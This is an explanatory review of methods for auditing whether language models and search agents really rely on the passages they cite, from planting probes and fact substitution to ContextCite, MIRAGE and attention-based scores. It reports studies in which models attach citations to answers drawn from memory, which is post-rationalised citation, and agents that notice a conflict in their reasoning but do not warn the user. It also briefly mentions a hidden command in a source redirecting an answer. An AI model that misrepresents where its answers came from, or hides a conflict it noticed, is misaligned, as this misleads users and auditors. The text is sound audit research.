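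Knowing when a source was found can also help, and an AI system can record this more reliably than people can remember it. If a log shows that the system first retrieved a document after finishing a sentence, the document can't have influenced that sentence. Earlier retrieval doesn't prove influence, because the system may have ignored the document. Agents that revise their drafts would also need to save each version, since a document found late could still lead the agent to change the wording or keep a claim it would otherwise have deleted.

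## Testing an AI's reliance by changing its sources

An auditor who can edit a model's sources can test which ones it used. Researchers have tried two main kinds of edit. In the planting probe, they copy a few words of the model's answer into a passage it did not cite and check whether the citation moves there. In value substitution, they replace a fact throughout the passages and check whether the answer changes to match. Planting has moved 2% to 57% of citations, and researchers using value substitution have traced 1% to 16% of answers to the model's memory. These ranges measure different things, and both depend heavily on how the researchers set up the test.

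### Planting words in an uncited passage

Wallat and colleagues ran the first planting probe in 2024. They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries that Wikipedia can answer, and the model received five passages with each one. The probe rests on a simple requirement: if the answer stays the same, adding irrelevant material should not change which document the model cites for it. It has four steps:

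1. The model answers a question and cites passages.
2. The researchers take a short cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that statement.

When the researchers planted the words in a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases (116 of 936). It did so in 57% of cases when it had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when it had cited the passage for something else.

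Part of this gap may arise because Command R+ predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite before it writes, so it can discard a random passage before the planted words have any effect. It had already predicted that the passages in the 57% group were relevant.

The percentages count only cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time. Counting the other cases as citations that didn't move would lower the rate for random passages from 12% to about 9%. The experiment also had no comparison run without planted words.

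### Subtracting the rate without planting

Putting a random passage in the prompt changes two things at once, because both the passage and the planted words are new. The model might have cited the new passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore repeated the probe with a control, in which the model sees the same passages without the planted words:

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

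They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and three search agents trained from it by reinforcement learning. From each cited sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and added them to the end of another passage. They then found the sentence in the new answer that was most like the original one and checked whether it cited the altered passage. The rates were mostly similar across the four models.

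In their main test, they planted the words in a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. Removing the words restores the original prompt exactly. Because the model always chose the most likely next token, it then gives its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that claim. The control rate is therefore zero by design, and the raw rate equals the attributable rate.

| Questions | Passages from | Citations that moved | Attributable rate | 95% interval |
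|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4% to 17.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2% to 12.0% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8% to 18.2% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8% to 3.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven. Pooling the three datasets gives 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. RAGTruth has web passages and longer answers, and the experiment can't show which of these lowers the rate. The rate differs fivefold between datasets, so a rate from one of them is weak evidence about the model in general.

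The control mattered less than expected for random passages. Without planted words, the four models cited a passage from an unrelated question in 17 of 7,625 cases. Subtracting these citations left the base model with attributable rates of 10.8%, 4.4%, 7.6% and 2.1% on the same four datasets.

In a third version of the probe, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then counted any citation of that passage in the new answer. The raw rates ranged from 79% to 90%, but they don't measure the effect of the planted words, because the researchers had chosen only passages that the model already cited. On Natural Questions, the model cited the passage in 69 of 69 control cases, without the planted words, and in 58 of 69 with them, an attributable rate of −16%. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the original claim,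 the attributable rates were between 10.6% and 19.7%.

Wallat and colleagues got their 55% from passages of this kind, but this artefact shouldn't explain their figure, because they describe checking citations for the particular statement. They also found 57% for relevant, uncited passages, while Khan and Bhuyan found at most 14.8% for their base model and at most 18.6% for the agents trained from it. Wallat and colleagues' filter on repeated statements can't fully explain this difference, since the 57% would still be about 38% without it. The remaining gap could come from the models, the prompts or the choice of planted words.

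### What a moved citation means

Research on a model's internal activations offers one explanation of why a few words can move a citation. van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question with a relevant document and then with an irrelevant one. They copied activations from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of opening a citation bracket rather than ending the sentence. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", copying the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. They infer that the model marks a name in the question if that name has already appeared in the document.

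If other models do something similar, they may cite a passage largely because it shares names with the question. The cartoon summary in the Heath Ledger example mentioned Batman and the Joker before Khan and Bhuyan added four words to it. Citing passages for shared names would also fit the higher rates for relevant passages than for random ones. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model chooses its citation in parallel with answering, since the activation at the answer itself was not among the most decisive. But they did not trace how the model produced the answer, so this remains a hypothesis.

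Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage may be legitimate, because it now contains words from the claim and the prompt tells the model to answer from the passages. The planted words "Heath Ledger plays the" don't name the role, but four words can state a complete fact, such as "Canberra is Australia's capital". A model that cites a passage containing those words is citing a source that supports its answer, and it may have got the answer there the second time. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this happened. They also planted the words only at the end of a passage, so position may account for some of the effect.

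The probe can also miss unfaithful citations. A model that answers from memory and then looks for the passage that best matches its answer will keep its original citation if the original passage still matches better than the altered one. The share of citations that move shows how easily superficial changes affect the choice of citation, but the share that are unfaithful could be higher or lower.

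### Replacing a fact throughout the passages

Value substitution tests the answer instead of the citation. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge applied it to five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and to Llama-3.1-8B. For each model they used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that need a fairly long answer. The procedure is:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages, with citations.
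2. Software finds a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
3. It replaces that number everywhere in the passages and their titles with a false one.
4. The model answers the question again.
5. If the new answer contains the false number, the researchers label it contextual, meaning that it came from the passages. If it contains the original number, they label it parametric, meaning that it came from memory.

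For a question about the cast of *Smokey and the Bandit*, the software changed the film's year to 1952 in the passages. The 7B model still wrote 1977 and cited three passages, none of which now contained that year. When the software changed the first iPhone's launch year to 1967, the same model wrote that Apple had released it on 29 June 1967. The absurd date shows that the model took the year from the passages.

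| Model | Answers from memory | Rate | 95% interval | Records where the model objected to the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 4.5% to 9.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 6.1% to 11.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 6.0% to 11.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 10.4% to 16.9% | 25.7% |
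| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 12.6% to 19.4% | 0.9% |

Within the Qwen family, larger models answered from memory more often, although the evidence comes mostly from the smallest and largest models. Model family mattered at least as much as size. Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory nearly twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size.

Larger models presumably remember more facts, but a model that knows a fact may not use it. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without any passages. It could produce the original number in 220 cases, but in 191 of those it followed the edited passages when it had them. In the 205 cases where it couldn't produce the number, six answers were still labelled parametric. The passages may have helped the model recall those numbers, or some of the labels may be wrong.

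Answers from memory usually came with citations. In the four models larger than 1.5B parameters, 89% to 100% of these answers had a citation, about the same as for answers drawn from the passages. In the edited run, the cited passages contradicted the answer. In the original run they agreed with it, so if the model also answered from memory then, its citations were post-rationalised.

### How the size of the edit changes the rate

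The researchers varied how far they moved the dates and found that a model is more likely to accept a date that is off by three years than one off by 150.

| Size of the edit | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (default) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

The rates in the main table therefore depend on an arbitrary choice. They also partly measure good judgement, because a model that rejects an impossible date may have read the passage and noticed the mistake. Some edits were more extreme than intended because the software treated only numbers from 1600 onwards as years and multiplied smaller ones. For example, it moved the beginning of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866. The smallest edits come closest to testing where the answer came from, because a model has the least reason to find them implausible.

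The rate for the 7B model also rose when the prompt included example answers, from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference.

Value substitution also works only on answers that contain a suitable number. About 70% of the ASQA answers did, but only 132 of 800 ELI5 answers (longer explanations) and 174 of 800 QAMPARI answers (lists) did. The 7B model's rates were 4.5% on ELI5, based on four parametric answers, and 2.4% on QAMPARI, based on three.

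### Unedited titles and disputed labels

The researchers' results were much higher at first, because their software changed the passages but not their titles. If the year in a passage about the "2016 Summer Olympics" was changed to 2029, the model could still read 2016 in the title. If it then answered 2016, the protocol labelled the answer as coming from memory.

They discovered this when people checked 97 labels without seeing the software's decisions. The checkers disagreed with 18 of the labels, and 15 of those disagreements had this cause. After the researchers also edited titles and excluded numbers that appeared in the question, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On QAMPARI it fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. The uncorrected rates had all been between 12% and 22%, and the researchers had at first interpreted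 that similarity as a stable finding across datasets.

With the corrected protocol, three graduate students each judged the same 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B. They agreed moderately with the automatic labels (kappas of 0.64, 0.57 and 0.54) and slightly less with one another (0.49 to 0.60). Their majority verdict matched the automatic label in 83% of cases (kappa 0.66).

In 18 of the 20 cases where most of the students disagreed with the software, the software had labelled the answer contextual and the students thought it came from memory. In 15 of those 18, the model had repeated the false number while objecting to it.

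### The model that noticed the edit

Qwen2.5-14B flagged a problem with the edited date in 140 cases, about a quarter of its records. For example, when the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that date, cited two passages and added a warning that the dates seemed "unusually high". About four fifths of these cases involved years that weren't in the future but conflicted with what the model had learned. When the edit moved the date by only two to five years, the model still flagged it in 7.9% of its records. The smaller Qwen models almost never flagged the edits.

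The model's rate depends greatly on how one classifies these answers. The researchers count them as contextual, which gives 13.3%. Leaving them out gives 20.0% (56 of 280), and counting them all as parametric would give 46.7% (196 of 420). Counting them as contextual seems right if the question is where the stated year came from, since the model could only have got the false year from the passages. But the model must also have drawn on memory to object to the year, and a single label can't record both sources.

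An objection also shows that the model detected something odd about the test. If larger models detect this more often, value substitution will increasingly measure how they handle suspicious documents, which may differ from how they use ordinary ones. But one 14B model is too little evidence of a general trend, and Llama-3.1-8B objected in under 1% of its records.

### Why the two rates measure different things

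Both groups tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions from QAMPARI. The planting probe moved 9.1% of citations, and value substitution traced 2.4% of answers to memory. The first result concerns how the model chooses a citation and the second where it got the answer, so they would be compatible even if the samples had been large and the prompts identical.

Suppose a model reads a satellite's launch date in one passage and states it correctly in a sentence citing that passage. When an auditor copies part of that sentence into a second passage, the model cites the second passage instead. When the auditor changes the date in every passage, the model's answer changes too. The model relied on its sources for the date, but its choice of citation was unreliable. Another model remembers the date and always cites the passage that matches it most closely. Its citation may not change in the first test, but it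 will still give the old date when the passages change. An auditor who ran only one of these tests would find a problem in only one of the models.

Neither rate estimates how many citations are unfaithful overall, and neither does their sum. Some citations would fail both tests, and others could pass both and still be unfaithful. Value substitution, for example, changes every passage that contains the number, so it can show that the model took the number from the passages, but not whether it used the passage it cited.

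### Reading a passage and resisting it

A model can use its sources and still reject a false edit, in which case value substitution would count it as answering from memory. Lai and Huang (2026) provide evidence in *FutureBench* that this could happen often. They paired 3,629 questions about news events with passages written to support a false answer. In one prompt, they told the models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed if the two conflicted.

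With this prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 42.7% of older events and 92.0% of events after its training data ended. It resisted most of the false passages about older events, but it was not ignoring passages in general, because true passages raised its accuracy on those questions from 78% to 92.3%.

The instructions also affected how often the models adopted the false answer. A second prompt told them to check whether the passage was trustworthy but to treat it as the main basis for their answer. With the same questions and passages, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 74.8% of the older events under this prompt, compared with 42.7% under the first. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. An auditor using value substitution would therefore conclude that these models answer from memory far more often under the first prompt than under the second.

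Lai and Huang had one language model write the passages and judge the answers. A second model agreed with its verdicts on 92% of a sample of 200, but no people checked them. The choice of judge can affect the result. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write text from true and false data. One judge rated the texts based on false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale, while another gave a difference three to four times as large. *Cited but Unused* avoids this problem by having software search for the exact number. The search makes some mistakes, such as finding "1982" in "1982-83", but excluding the affected answers only moved the 7B model's rate from 8.2% to 8.0%.

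### Tests on search agents

Search agents write their own queries and can look for further evidence, so they can check an edited page more thoroughly than a model can check a passage placed in its prompt. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14 models and 418 factual questions. Before the search results reached the agent, another model rewrote them so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text.

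As with the edited dates, the more plausible a false answer was, the more often the agents adopted it. When the results contained an answer that had once been correct or was easily confused with the truth, such as the name of a former German chancellor, the agents adopted it 68.0% of the time on average. They adopted invented names and implausible numbers 36.9% of the time, and unrelated answers, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, 12.6% of the time.

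On questions the models had answered correctly without searching, they still adopted the plausible false answer 56.4% of the time. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, when given the altered results. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on some of the questions. These models adopted about half of the plausible false answers, and 33% to 40% of those that contradicted a correct answer they had given without searching.

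This is strong evidence that search results can determine an agent's answer even when the agent has a correct one in memory. In the other 32% of cases, the agents may have answered from memory, declined to answer, or made a different mistake. The study didn't measure citations, so it can't show whether the agents cited the page that misled them.

When agents adopted false results from a search or code tool, only 4.2% of their final answers contained a warning. Most of these warnings came from one model, Muse, which included one in half of the answers where it adopted a false search result. Without Muse, the figure was 1.5%. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted false search results, 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user. An auditor who looks for objections only in the final answer, as *Cited but Unused* did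 with Qwen2.5-14B, could therefore miss most cases where an agent detected the edit.

*CITECHOICE* (2026) used a test related to the planting probe on agentic search. It paired documents that contained the same evidence and changed only their presentation. Among pairs that human checkers confirmed, changing a document's rank in the search results shifted its chance of being cited by 9.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.8 to 16.7). Changing its structure shifted it by 5.9 points (0.3 to 12.0), though a second statistical test cast doubt on that result. Since both documents already supported the claim, this design avoids the objection that planting words gives a passage new support. A citation that changes with rank could still be faithful, because the agent may have read the higher-ranked document first and taken the answer from it.

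The effect of removing documents altogether is harder to interpret in an agent. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a test of six models on difficult research questions. Without a search tool, the models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. When they could search a collection from which the documents supporting the answer had been removed, they answered only 6.2% correctly. Some of the remaining documents looked relevant but were misleading, and these apparently led the agents away from answers they could have given from memory.

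Even if an agent's answer disappears when an auditor removes the supporting documents, the agent may not have relied on them. It may have already known the answer and used the search only to confirm it. The agent's queries provide some support for this. In every model examined, more than half of the queries began from information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning. When a search returned the supporting evidence, that evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds in fewer than a third of cases.

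## Measuring which passage influenced the answer

Value substitution can't show which of several passages a model used. Attribution scores are meant to show this by rating each passage separately. Scores from deleting passages are the easiest to interpret, but they can miss a passage the model used if its fact is also available elsewhere.

### Deleting one passage at a time

The drop in log-probability introduced earlier is called the leave-one-out score. The model doesn't write a new answer when an auditor deletes a passage. It recalculates how probable the original one is. To score a single statement $y$, the auditor also keeps the text $a$ that comes before it in the answer:

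$$\text{score}(s_i) = \log p(y \mid C, Q, a) - \log p(y \mid C \setminus s_i, Q, a)$$

If the probability of the statement falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. A negative score means the passage made the statement less likely.

Because $a$ stays in place, a fact stated earlier in the answer will remain probable after the auditor deletes its source. The auditor should therefore score the first mention of a fact. The same problem can arise when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, since the reasoning may already contain the fact.

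The computation needed grows with the number of passages. *AttriBoT* (2024) explains that the model has to process the text once with the full context and once for each deletion. If the sources are single sentences in a long context, this can take far more computation than writing the answer.

### Fitting a model to random deletions

ContextCite, the method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deletes many sources at once and works out their separate effects statistically:

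1. It keeps or deletes each source at random, with equal probability.
2. The model calculates the probability $p$ of the original statement with only the remaining sources in the prompt.
3. ContextCite converts $p$ to log-odds, which suit a linear model better because they have no upper or lower limit.
4. After repeating this, for example 32 times, it fits a linear model to the results.

With $v_i = 1$ if source $i$ was kept and 0 if it was deleted, the linear model is

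$$\ln\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of source $i$. In one example, a model answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from an article of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights, one per sentence, from 32 results. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. This works if only a few sources matter, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this is usually true. In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

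ContextCite tested its scores by deleting the highest-scoring sources and measuring how far the statement's log-probability fell, and by checking whether the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. With 32 deletions, its scores matched or beat those from attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out. But both tests measure the effect of deletion, so they favour methods that estimate that effect.

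When a source contained a hidden command that changed the model's answer, ContextCite gave that source the highest score more than 95% of the time. This is an easy case for any deletion method, because the model would be very unlikely to give that answer from memory or from another source.

### Two passages with the same fact

Suppose someone asks for the height of a new dam. Passages A and B both say 87 metres, and the model can't know the figure from its training. The probability that it answers "87 metres" might be as follows:

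| Passages kept | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| A only | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| B only | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 |

Deleting either passage alone lowers the log-probability by only $\ln(0.95/0.94) \approx 0.01$, so both have leave-one-out scores near zero. Deleting both lowers it by $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$. An auditor who looked only at the leave-one-out scores would wrongly conclude that the passages had not influenced the answer.

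A linear model handles this case better. If all four combinations are equally common, the weight of A is the average log-odds with A minus the average without it:

$$w_A = \frac{2.94 + 2.75}{2} - \frac{2.75 - 2.94}{2} \approx 2.94$$

B gets the same weight. If A had been the only passage with the height, its weight would have been about 5.89, so the two copies each get half the credit. In practice the LASSO penalty lowers both weights a little, and with few deletions one copy may get more credit than the other by chance.

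Shapley values, which come from game theory, also divide credit between duplicate passages. They average what a passage contributes over every order in which the passages could be added. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three AI agents that give the same perfect answer, so any group that includes at least one of them earns 14 points. Leave-one-out gives each agent zero, while the Shapley value gives each a third of the points, about 4.7. But calculating exact Shapley values requires the result for every subset of passages, and 20 passages have more than a million subsets.

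### How often copies hide reliance

Long documents often state the same fact in more than one place. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 420 questions from two benchmarks that list the location of the evidence for each answer. In their main sample of questions about long PDFs, 19.5% had a copy of a required fact outside the listed location. In one report, the share of voters who had noticed more mudslinging than in past elections appeared in two charts and two passages of text, but the benchmark listed only one chart. An AI model did the labelling, and two people who reviewed part of it found that it had mostly missed copies, so the true share is probably higher.

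They then hid parts of the pages from four models, using prompts that always included a copy, and checked whether correct answers stayed correct. When only the listed location was hidden, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when all known copies were hidden. Between 41% and 56% of the answers stayed correct when one location was hidden but became wrong when all were. Each percentage comes from only 25 to 32 answers. The questions were selected because they had copies, so the results show how badly a single deletion can mislead when there are copies, but not how often it misleads in general.

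Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on one of the models. Without copies, the highest-ranked block of text containing the fact ranked 2.7 on average. With copies, it ranked 13.0 and its score fell to about a third. The copies' combined score was about the same as a single block's score without copies, much as in the dam example.

One remedy is to delete equivalent passages together. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) groups passages with the same meaning and gives each group one score. Yuan and colleagues had a model find and verify copies before hiding them. This reduced the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38% in the three models they compared directly. Hiding every block that contained the key number or phrase reduced it further, but hid three times as much of the page.

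Deleting every copy of a fact shows whether the answer depends on that fact, but not which copy the model read. If a model cites passage A, and deleting either A or B alone changes nothing, no combination of deletions can show whether the model cited the copy it used. An overseer who wants to correct the fact can still learn that correcting only one of the passages may not change the answer.

### When the model already knows the fact

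The model's memory acts like another copy that the auditor can't delete. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this by training three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and comparing attribution scores before and after. Each question came with six passages, three from the collection and three from texts not used in this training.

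After training, scores fell for ContextCite and two other methods that use the probability of the answer, but changed only slightly for a fourth method, which uses the model's internal states. The passages' rankings also changed, with agreement between the rankings before and after training ranging from 0.34 to 0.56 across the four methods, where 1 means identical. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33 on this measure, so some of the rankings were hardly more stable than chance.

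Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned the fact. But a low score can correctly predict the effect of deleting the passage, since the model may now give the same answer without it. That doesn't mean the model ignored the passage when it wrote the original answer. Trinh and colleagues also found that the methods could barely distinguish passages in the training collection from others, but whether a passage was in the collection shows what the model had seen in training, not what it used.

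### Comparing output distributions

Leave-one-out considers only the tokens that the model actually wrote. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, instead compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token. Their method, ARC-JSD, deletes one sentence at a time and adds up the change at each position $j$ in the answer:

$$\text{score}(s_i) = \sum_j \text{JSD}\left(P_j \,\|\, P_j^{-i}\right)$$

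Here $P_j$ is the distribution with the full context and $P_j^{-i}$ the distribution without sentence $i$. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $P'$ with average $M$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, P') = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}(P' \,\|\, M), \qquad \text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_t P(t) \ln\frac{P(t)}{M(t)}$$

The JSD is zero if the distributions are identical and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69. A single very unlikely token therefore can't dominate the score the way it can in leave-one-out. But the score is never negative, so a sentence that made the answer less likely can score as high as one that made it more likely. Copies cause the same problem as in leave-one-out, because ARC-JSD also deletes one sentence at a time.

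ARC-JSD also needs the same number of model runs as leave-one-out. On a benchmark with about 94 sentences per question, that is about 95 runs, compared with 32 or 256 for the versions of ContextCite that Li and colleagues tested. They report that ARC-JSD found the sentence the benchmark lists as evidence more often than the other methods did. This result is more direct evidence about which sentence supports the answer than about which one the model relied on.

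### Tracing context-sensitive words

MIRAGE, a method by Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, first looks for the words in an answer that depend on the context. It runs the model on the same answer with all the passages and with none, and measures how much the next-token distribution changes at each position:

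$$m_i = \text{KL}\left(P_i^{\text{with context}} \,\|\, P_i^{\text{without context}}\right)$$

The simplest version of MIRAGE selects tokens whose value is at least one standard deviation above the average for the answer. This step is less vulnerable to copies than leave-one-out, because removing the whole context removes every copy at once. It can still miss words the model would have written from memory.

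MIRAGE then traces each selected token $y_i$ to the context. It finds the token $y_i'$ that the model would have preferred without the passages, and calculates how sensitive the choice between the two is to each context token $c_j$:

$$a_{ij} = \left\lVert \nabla_{c_j}\left(p(y_i) - p(y_i')\right) \right\rVert$$

The gradient measures the effect of a very small change to the numbers that represent $c_j$. MIRAGE keeps the context tokens with the largest values, such as the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. The procedure takes two forward passes through the model, plus one backward pass for each selected token to compute the gradients.

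Because both cut-offs are relative, MIRAGE can cite a document even when the context barely influenced the answer. If every $m_i$ in an answer is tiny, the largest may still exceed the average by a standard deviation, and some context tokens will always be in the top 5%. An auditor should therefore check the size of $m_i$ as well as the final citations.

Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgments of whether each document supported an answer. The simplest version of MIRAGE agreed with people 83.4% of the time, and a version with a threshold tuned on 142 human-labelled examples agreed 86.7% of the time. An entailment model using machine translation reached 84.2%. These are good results for finding supporting documents, but the human judges could not know which documents the model had used.

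One of Qi and colleagues' examples shows how support and reliance can get mixed up. A model wrote that people can prevent false alarms by entering a code on a keypad, and cited a document that says the code stops a siren after it has gone off. MIRAGE attributed the statement to no document. Qi and colleagues count this as correct because the document doesn't support the statement. But if the model had misread the document, the document would have caused the error, and a reliance score should have identified that document as the source.

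### Attention scores

Most language models use attention to pass information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head assigns weights to earlier tokens that determine how much information it takes from them. An obvious way to score a passage is to add up the weights its tokens receive and average the total over all heads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a score of this kind performed nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

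Heads differ greatly in how useful they are for attribution. When Phi-3.5-mini listed the distances of an American football player's field goals, one head in layer 19 gave high weights to the three distances in the source text, while two other heads focused on apparently unrelated words. The method AT2, introduced by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learns how much to rely on each head:

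$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h} A_{\ell h}(s)$$

$A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to source $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, AT2 deletes random sources in a set of training examples and adjusts the coefficients until the scores predict the effects of these deletions. It then needs no deletions for new answers. It performed about as well as methods that make many deletions for each answer, with a fraction of the computation. But since AT2 learns to predict the effects of deletions, it may well have the same problems with copies and memory as those methods.

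Buchmann and Gurevych tested three ways of weighting the heads: equally, by selecting a few useful ones, and with AT2. The last two almost always worked better than equal weights. All three were worse at finding documents that were needed for an answer but didn't state it. They also did worse when the prompt included the model's written reasoning, and improved when the researchers masked it. The researchers judged each method by whether it found supporting documents, so these results don't establish which documents influenced the answer.

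A high attention weight doesn't guarantee influence, because the head may take information that makes no difference to the next token. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, combine the attention weight $\lambda_i$ of token $i$ with the information $v_i$ taken from it and a gradient $g$:

$$\text{score}(i) = \max\left(0, \sum_c g_c \lambda_i v_{ic}\right)$$

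The sum runs over the components $c$ of the information, and $g_c$ measures how strongly each one affects the model's preference for the next token. The method adds up the scores over several layers. A token scores highly only if the model attends to it and the information increases the model's preference for the word it wrote.

Huang and Chan also point out that deleting words to test scores can produce text unlike anything in the model's training, so the output may change because the input is strange. Softer tests, which blank out words at random according to their scores, may favor a method just because it gives higher scores on average and can therefore keep more words. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. With this change, their method did well when the test removed the important words, but no method was consistently best when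 the test kept only those words.

### Comparing hidden states

A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer. Yu and colleagues run a model with and without a passage and compare the hidden states at the last token. For layer $\ell$ they calculate

$$\text{LTS}_\ell = \left(h_\ell^{\text{with}} - h_\ell^{\text{without}}\right) \cdot v_\ell$$

The direction $v_\ell$ is the one along which these differences vary most across 100 sample passages. The result is one number per layer, and a simple classifier combines these numbers to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data.

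On 250 short Wikipedia passages, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. Methods that use only the probability of the passage's text reached 0.55 to 0.60. The training passages came from before March 2017 and the others from after February 2018, so the classifier may have partly detected unfamiliar recent events instead of unfamiliar text. Yu and colleagues controlled for topic, but the difference in dates remains. On another benchmark, the AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.55, about chance.

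Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not measure reliance. A model can take a fact from a supplied passage even if it saw that passage during training, and it can recall from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany even if the supplied passage was written yesterday. Yu and colleagues say that their method does not certify which source an individual answer used. It could help an auditor identify passages whose contents the model could realistically have recalled from memory, before testing those passages in other ways.

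### Access and cost

The table compares the methods for a context with $d$ sources.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Computation for a new answer | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Probability of a given answer | $d+1$ forward passes | Effect of deleting one source |
| ContextCite | Probability of a given answer | A chosen number of forward passes, such as 32 | Average effect over random deletions |
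| ARC-JSD | Probabilities of all possible tokens | $d+1$ forward passes | Change in the whole distribution |
| MIRAGE | Gradients | 2 forward passes, plus 1 backward pass per selected token | Sensitivity to small changes in the context |
| AT2 | Attention weights | At most 1 extra forward pass, after training | Predicted effect of deletion |
| Hidden-state comparison | Activations | 1 run with the passage and 1 without, after training | Whether the passage was probably in the training data |

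Customers of a commercial model usually can't see its gradients, attention weights or activations, and may not be able to get an answer's probability. They can still delete a passage, generate several new answers and compare them with the original, as *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* does. Generating several answers reduces the effect of random variation. A text similarity score, like the one in *ProvenAI*, also changes when an answer is only reworded, so the auditor should compare the facts instead.

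### Finding the parts of a model that trigger a citation

Attribution scores measure influence on the answer, but they don't explain why the model attached a particular citation. Van Dort and Heuss studied that question in the experiment described earlier, using activation patching to copy activations between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one. Copying from the relevant run can restore the model's preference for citing, and copying in the other direction can disrupt it.

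Let $L$ be the model's raw score for opening a citation bracket minus its score for ending the sentence with a full stop. The effect of a patch is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{irrelevant}}}{L_{\text{relevant}} - L_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

For example, if $L$ is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after patching, the patch has restored half of the preference for citing.

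Van Dort and Heuss found no single part that controls citation. Instead, they describe three stages:

- **Early layers** mark the matching name, as in the question about the capital of Uganda. The first layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, adds information to "Uganda" in the document. Later processing carries this information to "Uganda" in the question.
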